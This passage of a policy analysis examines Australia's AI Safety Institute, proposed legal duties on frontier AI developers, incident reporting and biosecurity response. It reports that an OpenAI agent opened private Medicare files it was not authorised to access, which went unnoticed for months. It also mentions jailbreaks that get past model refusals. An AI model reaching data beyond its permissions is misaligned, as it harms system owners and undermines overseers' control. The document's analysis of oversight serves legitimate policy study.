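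There is a good argument for relying on partners. A model that helps a novice in London will help one in Canberra in much the same way, so repeating the British test would add little. Britain's institute had over 100 technical staff by late 2025. A company may also be more willing to give an unrestricted version of its model to one trusted institute than to ten. Fewer tests also mean that fewer people handle dangerous transcripts.

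The disadvantage is that other countries decide what to test and share. A partner that worries mainly about pandemics might never test whether a model can help someone attack wheat or cattle. It might also share a result on condition that the Institute not pass it to DAFF, the agency best placed to use it.

Australia's access to the models is also uncertain. In July 2026 the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests* said that American export controls had cut Australian researchers and companies off from the most advanced models the month before. ASD later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had access to the best models available, but that this was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". The agency's head, Abigail Bradshaw, said it was learning about abnormal AI behaviour largely from media reports and voluntary conversations, according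 to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*. She was speaking about AI in general, but the same dependence would affect biological testing.

Australia could reduce this problem by specialising in threats to farming. CSIRO and the agriculture department know a great deal about animal and plant diseases, and could work with the Institute to write a secret set of questions on these threats. Partners could run the questions on models that Australia can't access, and the Institute could offer the questions in return for British results on human diseases. This would cost far less than copying the British institute, and would cover a risk that Australia has more reason to worry about than most countries do.

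Partners' tests might also count under the laws the government is planning. According to Piper Alderman, the parliamentary committee on AI suggested in its final report that companies training models overseas could meet evaluation requirements through the network of institutes. Someone in Australia would still have to decide whether an overseas test was good enough. In November 2026 officials said the Institute itself would carry out independent safety assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That is a much larger job than its establishment papers describe.

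### Funding, independence and access

When the government announced the Institute, Australians for AI Safety called it a "great start" and immediately asked for more. Like campaigners, the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had asked for an institute, according to Information Age.

Alexander Saeri, the AI governance researcher who later signed the DNA letter, wanted the Institute to have enough money to hire sought-after specialists and pay for the computing needed to examine frontier systems. He also wanted it to concentrate on risks that could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The Institute's big challenge would be providing "meaningful support and advice" with the budget it had, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told ABC News. Weatherall reported strong support for a significant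 budget increase at the July forum where Charlton spoke, though an audience interested in AI safety was likely to support one. The parliamentary committee has since also recommended more money.

The government has given the Institute a broader focus than Saeri wanted. Conroy told the July forum that she planned to work on immediate harms, especially those affecting marginalised people, as well as frontier risks. Some experts prefer this broader focus because scams, discrimination and unsafe products already hurt Australians. But every new subject makes it harder for a small team to employ a virologist. Reserving a few positions for severe risks would protect that work while still letting the Institute address other harms.

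Chaney (2025), the independent MP who also signed the DNA letter, wrote that an effective institute must be "well-resourced and independent". Independence is a concern because DISR wants Australians to adopt AI and companies to invest in it. Its officials might therefore hesitate to publish a damaging test result about a company that ministers hope will build a data centre.

Moving the Institute out of the department would not necessarily solve this. The British institute is also part of a government department, yet it publishes evaluations of leading companies' models. Being inside government also makes it easier to obtain clearances and talk to intelligence agencies, which biological testing requires. Letting the head of the Institute publish results without a minister's approval, except where publication would endanger security, might give Chaney most of what she wants. It could also help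 with public trust, since people are less likely to be reassured by tests they never hear about. EIN Presswire reported that in a 2025 survey led by Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland, 90% of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had such an institute.

Noetel also wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley, partly to negotiate access to companies' models. Conroy has a different background, though the Australian AI Safety Institute has hired Australians from Silicon Valley. The Institute says it has memorandums of understanding with frontier labs. On its *About us* page, it doesn't name the labs or say whether it can test models before release or with their refusals turned off. For biological testing, these two kinds of access matter more than the number of agreements, because testing the public version after release mostly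 measures its safeguards and happens too late to delay the release.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the Institute small. It could take biological test results from Britain, and borrow scientists from CSIRO and cleared analysts from the intelligence agencies. It could then concentrate on telling Australian regulators what the results mean for them. No foreign institute will do this, and it requires judgement and good contacts more than a large budget. For instance, if a British test showed that a new model was much better at helping people obtain a certain kind of material, the Institute could ask DAFF whether its permits covered that material.

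Even a coordinating body needs some expertise of its own to notice when a partner's questions are out of date or a company has supplied a weaker version of its model. In November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, called for minimum capability requirements for people who independently test high-risk models. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the government's plan. For biology, a few cleared specialists who could design a test and question a partner's results would be a realistic start. They could also help DAFF if it carries out the review of DNA imports requested in the open letter.

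## Placing legal duties on AI developers

The Australian AI Safety Institute can test a model only if its developer cooperates or has put it online. On 10 November 2026, the government announced that it would require the biggest developers to undergo independent evaluation and meet five other duties. It had proposed broader rules in 2024 and dropped them in 2025. Whether the new duties cover biological weapons depends on definitions that nobody has published yet.

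### The guardrails, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024 the industry department, then under Ed Husic, published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. These would have required developers and businesses that use AI to test their systems, manage risks, keep records and show that they complied. The department argued that existing laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, and that AI needed rules to prevent harm.

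An AI system could count as high-risk because of how people used it, for example to choose between job applicants. A general-purpose model could count just because it was so capable that nobody could foresee all its uses. A chatbot that was good at virology would therefore have come under the guardrails even if its developer never meant it for biology. A protein-design tool is not general-purpose, so it would have come under them only if its use was high-risk.

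The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. Option 3 was a single AI Act for the whole economy, which a Senate committee chose in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). The committee also wanted the Act to explicitly list general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have made it hard for developers to argue that a chatbot was exempt. The Australian Academy of Science backed both the guardrails and an AI Act that year and urged the government to act quickly.

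The committee's Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed in their *Dissenting report*. They called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges and wanted policy to protect national security without infringing on the opportunities AI offers, including new jobs.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, objected on similar grounds. In an interim report in August 2025, it recommended that the government pause the guardrails until agencies had checked existing laws for gaps. Its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, also favoured using existing laws first and adding rules specific to a technology "only as a last resort". The Commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, with considerable uncertainty, and warned that badly designed regulation could stifle adoption.

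The government took much the same view in the National AI Plan of December 2025. It would clarify laws that apply to any technology, publish guidance for business and set up the Institute, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*

Experts were divided. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, who likened the approach to using road rules to regulate drones. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the approach, arguing that AI has so many uses that the government should look for specific gaps before it legislates.

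Selvadurai's argument is strong for most uses of AI. If a bank's software discriminates against a customer, an anti-discrimination law already applies, and a regulator can review whether it works well enough. Advice on growing a virus is different because no regulator has a law about it to review. In April 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed the economy-wide laws that protect Australians from AI, including privacy, consumer and workplace laws. None of the laws it listed deals with pathogens. The same document records Home Affairs' view that AI "will almost certainly amplify and reshape" national security risks.

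Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, wrote to the government to object that it was ignoring physical dangers from AI and moving too slowly to keep up with the technology (*A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*). He hoped the Institute would improve matters.

### The July 2026 agenda

Anthony Albanese changed direction in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, promising legally binding Australian Standards for AI and creating the Office of AI to coordinate them. He said Australia should shape AI rather than be shaped by it, while giving investors certainty. Mansour and colleagues took this to mean that companies would have to accept conditions to enter the Australian market.

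At that stage the conditions mostly concerned data centres. In their release, Albanese and colleagues said large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and use water efficiently, and promised to protect artists' work. They mentioned safety among the requirements for companies but gave no detail. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) includes a promise by Albanese to respond when extremists and other bad actors misuse AI, which may be the closest he came to addressing biological misuse.

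The Academy of Science welcomed the Office but said coordination was not enough without investment in Australian research and computing. State and territory leaders discussed the planned laws in August and agreed that governments needed to manage data centres' effects on energy, water and land (National Cabinet, 2026).

The Australian Government's July *AI Consumer safety priorities* doesn't mention biology. It lists a digital duty of care, privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer law and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. The attorney-general, the ministers for communications and workplace relations, and the three ministers with industry, Treasury and technology roles put their names to it, but the health, agriculture and home affairs ministers did not.

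This omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ministers called the list "not exhaustive" and pointed to the Institute's tests of frontier models as separate work. Still, the digital duty of care is the only priority on the list that might cover a chatbot's answers about virology. It would require AI companies to address potential harm in advance. But the government has described it mainly as protection for people who use online services, whereas a chatbot that helps a user with a pathogen endangers other people.

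Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, welcomed the renewed energy in AI policy. Parliament added to it on 20 August by setting up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*).

### The six duties

The government began to focus on AI models themselves after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Defence minister Richard Marles wanted better risk management and independent assessment of models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese said nobody could turn AI off, but the government could shape it in Australia's interest.

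According to Piper Alderman, a frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation of its models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes.

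A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Institute would supply technical expertise. Each duty matches a recommendation in the committee's letter of 12 October. UA.News reported that the committee's chair, Labor's Jo Briskey, and its deputy chair, the Liberals' Jonno Duniam, both signed the letter. Coalition members of the Senate committee had opposed an AI Act two years earlier, so Duniam's signature suggests that duties limited to a few large developers are more likely to survive a change of government.

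Many details of the law are undecided. Piper Alderman asks whether it will identify frontier companies by the computing power they use, their models' capability, their revenue or something else. The government hasn't said how large the penalties will be, whether directors could be personally liable, or whether the regulator will be a new agency or part of an existing one. It also has to define "serious risk", "incident" and "rapidly", and decide how evaluators would protect companies' commercial secrets.

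The timetable seems to have slipped. In October UA.News reported that the government had aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. After the November announcement, cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* ("Australia places greater obligations on AI developers") said the bill would probably enter Parliament in early 2027 and gave no start date for the duties. The government has promised to consult before then, and no bill had appeared by early December.

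In its final report, the committee recommends that evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman. It also recommends a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which could ask the new regulator what it has done about a particular risk. The government has not yet said which of these proposals it accepts.

### Whether "serious risks" includes biological weapons

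Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, had already listed biological risks among the dangers of frontier AI. The committee also called for monitoring of AI's use in biological weapons, although UA.News describes this as separate from the committee's recommendations on reporting and audits.

The drafters could still leave biology out by accident, because the announcement followed a hacking incident and one of the government's releases that day was titled "Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents". If the law said only "serious risks", a company could run a thorough cybersecurity programme, do little about biological risks, and then dispute whether the law required more.

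The European Union avoided this problem by naming the risk. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet them. The code lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first includes accidents as well as attacks. A developer has to consider whether its model would make a weapon much easier to obtain or much more harmful.

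The developer must then set an acceptable level of risk, test the model against it, add safeguards if the model fails and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it meets its duties under the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Australia could copy the European code's list into its own law in a sentence or two. This would add very little burden for companies that signed the code, because they have already promised to do the assessments. It would not guarantee good assessments, since the code also lets developers set their own acceptable level of risk.

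### What the other duties would do

Of the six duties, allowing independent evaluation could do the most for biosecurity, if evaluators can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An evaluator with employee-like access could see the company's own biological test results and ask why it had dismissed a worrying one. But the duty to "allow" evaluation doesn't require the model to pass, and as announced, none of the six duties clearly lets the regulator stop a release. If the Institute found that a model gives novices dangerous help with a virus, the company would still have met its duty to allow the test. The regulator would have to show that releasing the model breached the duty to manage serious risks, which would be hard if the law set no standard for an acceptable model.

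Security controls help protect against theft. A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the company's filters or logs, just as if the company had published it. The duty would also apply during development, which matters because companies may keep their most dangerous models on their own computers without releasing them. Protection against theft does not stop a paying customer from getting past a model's refusals, so the law would also need to treat such jailbreaks as a risk to manage or as a failure of security.

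It is unclear whether a biological jailbreak would be a notifiable incident, because it involves no break-in and the only sign of it may be a conversation in the company's records.

Published safety frameworks would let outsiders compare a company's promises with its behaviour. Google, for instance, has described the point at which a model could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker. If the company had to publish that threshold and its reasons for thinking a new model fell below it, a virologist could challenge both. However, a company might write a vaguer framework once a regulator could punish it for breaking a specific one. A minimum standard for biological thresholds would help prevent this.

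The duty to respond to updated standards could allow the government to correct an early mistake. It might begin with cybersecurity and add detailed biological requirements after new evidence, perhaps from a laboratory trial with more recent models. The speed of such a change would depend on the drafting, because a minister or regulator can change a standard made under an Act in months, whereas changing a definition in the Act itself requires another vote in Parliament.

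### Biological tools and open-weight models

All six duties apply only to frontier AI, but being at the frontier is an imperfect test of biological danger. A model that gives useful help with a pathogen in 2026 will give the same help in 2028, so the law would need to keep applying to it after better models have replaced it at the frontier.

Participants at a meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that a single rule for general-purpose models and specialised biological design tools would be difficult because their risks are so different.

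The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications). ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴, a tenth as many. The rules probably wouldn't cover it even if its training had taken ten times as much computing, because the European Commission's guidance reserves the term "general-purpose" mainly for models that produce language, images or video.

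President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with this by setting two thresholds. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³. ESM3 would have exceeded the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the approach was barely tested.

A lower threshold would also cover harmless tools, because computing power is a poor guide to whether a model has learned about human viruses or wheat enzymes. Pannu (2025) suggested another approach in testimony to the US Congress, in which the American government's AI testing centre would define the "narrow subset" of biological models that pose risks to society. Pannu also asked for targeted controls on biological data, since what a model can do depends partly on what it learned from. For this reason, the developers of Evo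 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data.

Pannu's approach would suit Australia better than classing every protein tool as frontier AI. The Institute could draw up the list of tools with DAFF and the Gene Technology Regulator, who know which organisms matter. Most of the several hundred biological tools would stay off it, so their developers, often small university groups, would have no new paperwork. The few groups whose tools were listed would need help, because a laboratory of six researchers can't employ a safety team.

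Legal duties on frontier AI companies might still cover some biological tools indirectly. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers the risks that arise when general-purpose agents work with specialised software. The law could require a frontier company to test what its agent can do with common biological tools as well as alone. The tool's developer would have no duty, and an expert could still use the tool without the agent.

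Open-weight models raise the opposite difficulty. Some are clearly general-purpose, but several duties make little sense once anyone can download them. A developer can't protect published parameters from theft or detect an incident on a stranger's computer. But it can assess the model with its safeguards removed before release, and decide not to publish if the results are bad. The risk and evaluation duties for these models therefore have to apply before publication. The European Act partly reflects this, because it relaxes some duties for open models but not for those with systemic risk.

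The joint committee also wants more support for Australians who adapt open-weight models, partly so that the country depends less on foreign suppliers. Someone who changes a model could make it safer or weaken its safeguards. Lawmakers would have to specify when that person takes over the original developer's duties.

The government's description suggests this coverage, though the bill may differ:

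| Model | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot sold in Australia | Covered | Frontier model, and its developer operates here |
| Leading open-weight model from overseas | Uncertain | Its developer may have no business here |
| Older open-weight model | Probably outside | No longer at the frontier |
| Company's protein-design tool | Probably outside | Specialised, and usually needs less computing |
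| University's genome model | Probably outside | Specialised, and may have no company behind it |
| Frontier agent that uses a biological tool | Agent covered, tool probably not | The duties fall on the frontier company |

### Reaching a developer overseas

Almost all the AI companies that Australians worry about are foreign. The Constitution lets the Commonwealth make laws about foreign corporations, but it is less clear what the regulator could do if a foreign company ignored it.

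Legal duties would have most influence over a company with customers and property in Australia. OpenAI, for example, is involved in building a large data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times. A regulator could fine such a company or restrict its sales without a foreign court's help. The committee has separately proposed licences for AI infrastructure, and it wants the Australian Signals Directorate to get early access to frontier models that companies train in Australia.

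A company that sells only online is harder to pursue, although the regulator could still act through Australian businesses that resell its model. A developer that posts a free model online and earns nothing in Australia is the hardest to pursue. Australia could ask local cloud companies not to host the model, but people could download it from elsewhere.

An Australian court might be reluctant to order a foreign developer to withdraw a model worldwide, judging by a 2024 case about online content. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, tried to make the social media company X hide a video of a stabbing from users everywhere. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order requiring this, and the Commissioner dropped the case.

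The committee's idea of accepting tests by overseas AI safety institutes would spare foreign developers repeated work. Australia would still need the right to ask for more testing if the overseas institute had not tested for biological risk.

### Objections and competing requests

The Productivity Commission would accept new duties only as a last resort. Duties covering biological advice from AI models probably meet that standard, because no existing regulator can require developers to test chatbots for it. Good Ancestors published a gap analysis in August 2025, and the multiagency group on synthetic biology has had more than a year to find an existing law that could be used instead. Both facts weaken an objection the Commission could fairly make, that officials should finish their gap analysis before deciding.

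The Commission's concern about productivity was a stronger objection to the guardrails than it is to the November plan. The guardrails would have covered thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI to hire staff or assess loans, and these businesses should produce much of the economic gain from AI. The new duties fall on a handful of developers and would put that gain at risk mainly if those developers withheld their best models from Australia.

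Developers could withdraw their models from Australia, because it is a small market and compliance costs money. Australian researchers would then lose a useful tool, and the biological risk would hardly fall, since an attacker abroad could still use the model and a contagious pathogen could still reach Australia. The best way to prevent withdrawal is to ask for roughly what Europe already requires. A company is unlikely to abandon Australian customers to avoid sending the regulator an assessment it has already written. The committee has recommended following international standards where appropriate.

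Industry groups have complained about duplication. Bran Black of the Business Council of Australia accepted "sensible guardrails" in 2025 but warned that "duplicative regulations" would deter investment, according to IDM's *AI in the Workplace*. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry called the same proposals "unbalanced and impractical". Both were responding to a parliamentary report on AI at work, where employment law already applies, so their objection does not easily apply to biological testing. It would apply if a developer had to give the same information separately to the new regulator, Home Affairs and the Institute, but a single report shared between the three would avoid that.

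Advocates have asked for more than the November plan contains. The AI Act that Good Ancestors recommended would make developers assess their models and add safeguards before release. The plan's duties to manage risks and allow evaluation could achieve this, but the government hasn't said that companies must do either before releasing a model. The open letter of May 2026, in the text released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes three requests, but none would require the makers of biological tools to add safeguards.

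An August 2025 article in The Strategist, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, called for mandatory guardrails, a system for reporting incidents, and a law to clarify who is liable when someone misuses a model. The six duties do not cover liability. Penalties go to the government, while a hospital or farmer harmed in an attack would have to sue under existing law and prove that the developer's carelessness contributed. According to Information Age, the government's plans include a possible "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. That wording fits an AI agent that hacks a website better than it fits a chatbot whose advice a person uses in a laboratory.

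## Reporting and responding to an incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent took files it was not authorised to open from an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. This cyber incident had no connection to biology, but it is the best available evidence of how quickly an AI company tells Australian authorities that something has gone wrong.

### The Medicare portal

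OpenAI had assigned the agent to collect Australian public health data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The agent gathered published information but also opened private files containing general Medicare data. Reports differ on which systems it reached. HeadTopics reports three government websites, while the Guardian, as relayed in UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, reports Services Australia and three other systems. Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said the agent did not appear to have obtained anyone's personal details.

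OpenAI became aware of the incident in August. In mid-September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Defence minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a week earlier, before the company had formally notified the government. OpenAI apologised later that month.

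OpenAI therefore took at least a month to notice what its agent had done, and then about two weeks or more to report it. A legal deadline would shorten only the second delay, because it would run from when the company found out. To shorten the first, companies would have to monitor their agents more closely. The parliamentary committee's final report recommends "active risk monitoring" as well as reporting deadlines, according to Piper Alderman.

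OpenAI already had procedures for incidents. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it said it aimed to respond "in a rapid, coordinated way". The Medicare case shows that having this aim does not guarantee such a response.

Australia's existing rules on cyber incidents mostly require the victim to report. For example, the operator of a critical infrastructure asset must report a serious cyber incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it. This works if the victim notices the incident, as Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, did in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that Hugging Face announced a break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. The paper argues for stronger information-sharing requirements.

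Biological misuse may have no victim until somebody falls ill. If a person asks a chatbot for help with a virus, the company that runs the chatbot may have the only record of the request, so a delay in reporting could do far more damage than it did in the Medicare case.

### What the Rapid Review recommended

The prime minister's department reviewed the incident with the Office of AI, the Australian AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies. The review's title, as it appears in PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, limits it to government arrangements for "an AI-driven cyber incident". Three of its 18 recommendations could nevertheless affect how companies handle biological misuse:

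| Recommendation | What it asks the government to do | Possible use in a biological case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits | A company might have to report a user who sought help with a weapon |
| 4 | Explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses | A company could report a failed safeguard with less fear of punishment |
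| 8 | Consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, a "failure to prevent" offence, or both | Prosecutors might be able to charge a developer that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm |

The government has accepted all 18 recommendations and says it has started work on them. Accepting these three commits it only to considering and exploring what they propose. Albanese put it more strongly, telling reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting" (CNA, *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*). The government made a firmer promise in a separate announcement that day, which lists rapid notification among the six duties it plans to legislate.

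The examples in recommendation 3 are "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents involving agents. A chatbot that helps a malicious user fits neither well, because it is doing what the user asked. But the recommendation contains the words "including but not limited to", so the drafters could add biological misuse.

Recommendation 4 refers to "limited use" protections, which already exist for cyber incidents. If a company voluntarily tells the Australian Signals Directorate about an attack, regulators generally can't use that information to penalise the company. The aim is to encourage companies to ask for help before consulting their lawyers. The parliamentary committee's final report recommends extending the protections to some information that companies must provide, though regulators could still investigate independently and penalise companies based on what they found.

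Giving companies protection in exchange for reporting is reasonable for near misses. If a company discovers that a jailbreak made its model answer questions about pathogens, the government needs to know quickly, because the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models. But the protection should not cover a company that knew about the problem for months and reported it only after a journalist called. Ending the protection at the reporting deadline would give companies a reason to report promptly. Homeland Security News Wire pointed out in 2025 that aviation and healthcare already depend on incident reporting.

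Australia has had a "failure to prevent" offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to prove that senior managers knew. A similar offence for AI could avoid the difficulty of proving intent, because a model cannot have criminal intent in the way a person can, and perhaps no employee intended the harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by Bot Mutiny, wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

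The government has not published the review's findings or report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age. Withholding details of government computer systems may be justified, but without the report, outsiders cannot check why the agencies chose these recommendations or whether they considered any incident that did not involve computers.

Britain has the same gap. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting among the things missing from British AI regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). It also listed protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information when a company decides not to report.

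### When a customer asks for dangerous help

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had found five cases of misuse that might support the development of biological weapons. The cases included research on making human viruses more infectious and on making venoms and toxins deadlier, according to Lianhe Zaobao, which relayed the ABC's report. Anthropic said the users were all researchers outside the United States and that it had banned their accounts. Lianhe Zaobao's article does not name their countries or mention whether Anthropic told any government.

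If the users were researchers, they were probably more skilled than the novices in the uplift trials, and they may have been doing legitimate work. David Kainer, the Queensland computational biologist, notes in the same article that harmful and ordinary research often involve very similar analysis, and that overly strict limits could obstruct useful science. A company can ban someone for breaking its rules without evidence of a crime.

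If one of the five had been in Australia, Anthropic would not have had to tell the government, because the proposed duty to notify incidents is not yet law. It could still have chosen to contact the Australian Federal Police or the National Security Hotline, which passes tips to police and intelligence agencies. Australian privacy law lets a company disclose personal information if it reasonably believes this is necessary to lessen a serious threat to public health or safety, or to help police enforce the law. As an American company, Anthropic might well have gone to the FBI first and left the FBI to tell Australia.

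A DNA supplier that refused a suspicious order could contact the same agencies. Any staff it had in New South Wales might also have a duty to report the order, because it is an offence there to withhold useful information about a serious crime from the police without a reasonable excuse. However, that duty applies only to someone who knows or believes that a crime has taken place, and a supplier with a strange order usually only suspects one. The new American policy will require certified suppliers to report flagged orders, but Australia would benefit only if it received the reports.

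The federal police would probably lead an investigation into a suspected biological weapon. They work with state police and ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, in joint counter-terrorism teams. They could also ask DAFF, the agriculture department, and the Gene Technology Regulator for the suspect's permits and approvals.

All of this depends on someone first reporting the incident. When the independent MP Kate Chaney asked the federal police about OpenAI, they replied that they had "not received a formal report of crime" and had not begun a criminal investigation. If an AI company bans an Australian user and tells nobody, the police may have even less information. The user can then open an account with a competitor or download an open-weight model.

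Companies in the Frontier Model Forum can share some warnings with each other under an agreement that covers chemical, biological and cyber threats, among others. According to the Future of Life Institute, it applies to flaws that could compromise a model's safety, unauthorised access or manipulation, and worrying capabilities. The agreement might cover a user who got past a model's safeguards but not one who asked a series of individually harmless questions. The Institute found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear.

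The hardest question for an Australian law is how suspicious a company must be before it has to report. If companies had to report every conversation their filters flagged, police would receive the names of many virologists and would struggle to find the dangerous person among them. It might be better to require a report only when a company decides to ban an account after a specialist has reviewed it. Anthropic's five cases would have met that test if specialists had reviewed them, and a small team could investigate that many.

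Australian law already has a narrow reporting duty of this kind. Internet service providers and content hosts that learn someone is using their service to access child abuse material must refer the details to the federal police within a reasonable time. Child abuse material is easier to recognise than a dangerous question about biology, so a duty to report such questions would need clearer criteria and some protection for companies that report an innocent person in good faith.

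It would also need a proper contact point. OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox. HeadTopics reports that the new AI standards will specify how companies must notify the government. For a biological case, whoever receives the notice should be able to reach the police at any hour and have a biologist on call. Without the biologist, the police might treat a routine vaccine project as an emergency or overlook a request that would alarm a virologist.

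### Detecting a deliberate outbreak

If no company sent a warning, the first sign of an attack would probably be patients whose illness puzzled their doctors. State laws require doctors and laboratories to notify health departments of certain diseases. These laws should work well for a slightly altered version of a known virus, because standard tests might still detect it. But a new organism might produce only negative results until someone thought to sequence it.

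Investigators would suspect a deliberate release if people with no connection to each other fell ill at the same time, a disease appeared far from where it normally occurs, or the organism's genome contained features that are hard to explain by natural evolution. None of these would be proof. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from, so the government would almost certainly have to respond before it knew the cause.

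The states would treat patients, trace their contacts and close venues if necessary. The Australian Centre for Disease Control, an independent agency since January 2026, would bring together national data and advise governments, but it does not run state hospitals. Police would want to preserve samples and interview patients as witnesses, but doctors would want patients to speak freely about where they had been, and some patients might not do so if police were present. The agencies would need to agree in advance on who interviews patients and who keeps the samples.

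AI companies' records could help doctors choose a treatment sooner. If a suspect had used a chatbot, the logs might show which organism they were working on and whether they had changed it to resist a drug. This is a good reason to make companies keep records of accounts they ban for biological misuse, though the records would be dangerous if they leaked.

### Emergency powers and plans

The Biosecurity Act gives the Commonwealth its strongest powers in a human outbreak, but most of them apply only to listed diseases. The Director of Human Biosecurity can list a disease that may be communicable and may cause significant harm to human health, after consulting the states' chief health officers and the Director of Biosecurity. This can happen quickly, as it did when the Director listed the disease now known as COVID-19 on 21 January 2020, four days before Australia confirmed its first case.

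Once a disease is on the list, officials can order an infected person to isolate or have a medical examination. If the disease poses a severe and immediate threat on a nationally significant scale, the Governor-General can declare a human biosecurity emergency for up to three months at a time. The health minister can then impose almost any requirement needed to control the disease, even if it conflicts with other Australian laws. The COVID-19 emergency lasted from March 2020 to April 2022, and the minister used these powers to stop most Australians from travelling overseas.

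The Act allows these powers to be used before anyone knows whether an outbreak is natural. They are well suited to a contagious engineered virus but poorly suited to a toxin or to anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person. In those cases, governments would rely more on police powers and on the states' emergency and public health laws.

If livestock or crops were attacked, the Governor-General could declare a separate biosecurity emergency, which would give similar powers to the agriculture minister. The states would carry out most of the work on farms. For animal diseases, they would follow AUSVETPLAN, the national response plans that cover measures such as destroying infected animals and restricting movement. A farmer whose cattle fell ill would probably call a vet, not the police, so the vet would have to recognise signs of a deliberate attack.

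At least one published national plan covers deliberate biological attacks on people. The health department's 2018 plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents sets out how health agencies should work together in a major incident. An engineered pathogen should come within its scope, but the plan is older than today's chatbots and genome-design tools and was not written with a warning from an AI company in mind.

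Exercises would show whether the plans work together. Exercise Cumpston, held nationally on a large scale in 2006, simulated an influenza pandemic, so it tested hospitals and borders but not a criminal investigation. A more relevant scenario might begin with an overseas AI company reporting an Australian user on a Friday night. Two weeks later, a hospital would find a virus it could not identify. Officials would have to work out whether the two events were connected, and ministers would have to decide whether health or national security should lead the response.

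### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will first work on earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

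The companies' share is computing, credits for using their models, access to those models and technical support. Credits are useful to a laboratory that needs a lot of AI, but it can't use them to hire a virologist or buy a freezer. They also probably cost the companies less than their stated value. The £100 million of public money (about A$200 million) is therefore the better figure for comparison. It is almost seven times what the Australian AI Safety Institute will receive over four years for all its work, although the Cabinet Office does not say how many years the British money covers.

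The Lab will be an independent non-profit. It will work with Britain's health security, animal and plant health, and defence science agencies, so it could also help protect farms. It will depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for much of its computing and model access, which could make its scientists reluctant to criticise them. Such reluctance would matter more if the Lab also tested the companies' models for safety, but Britain has a separate institute for that.

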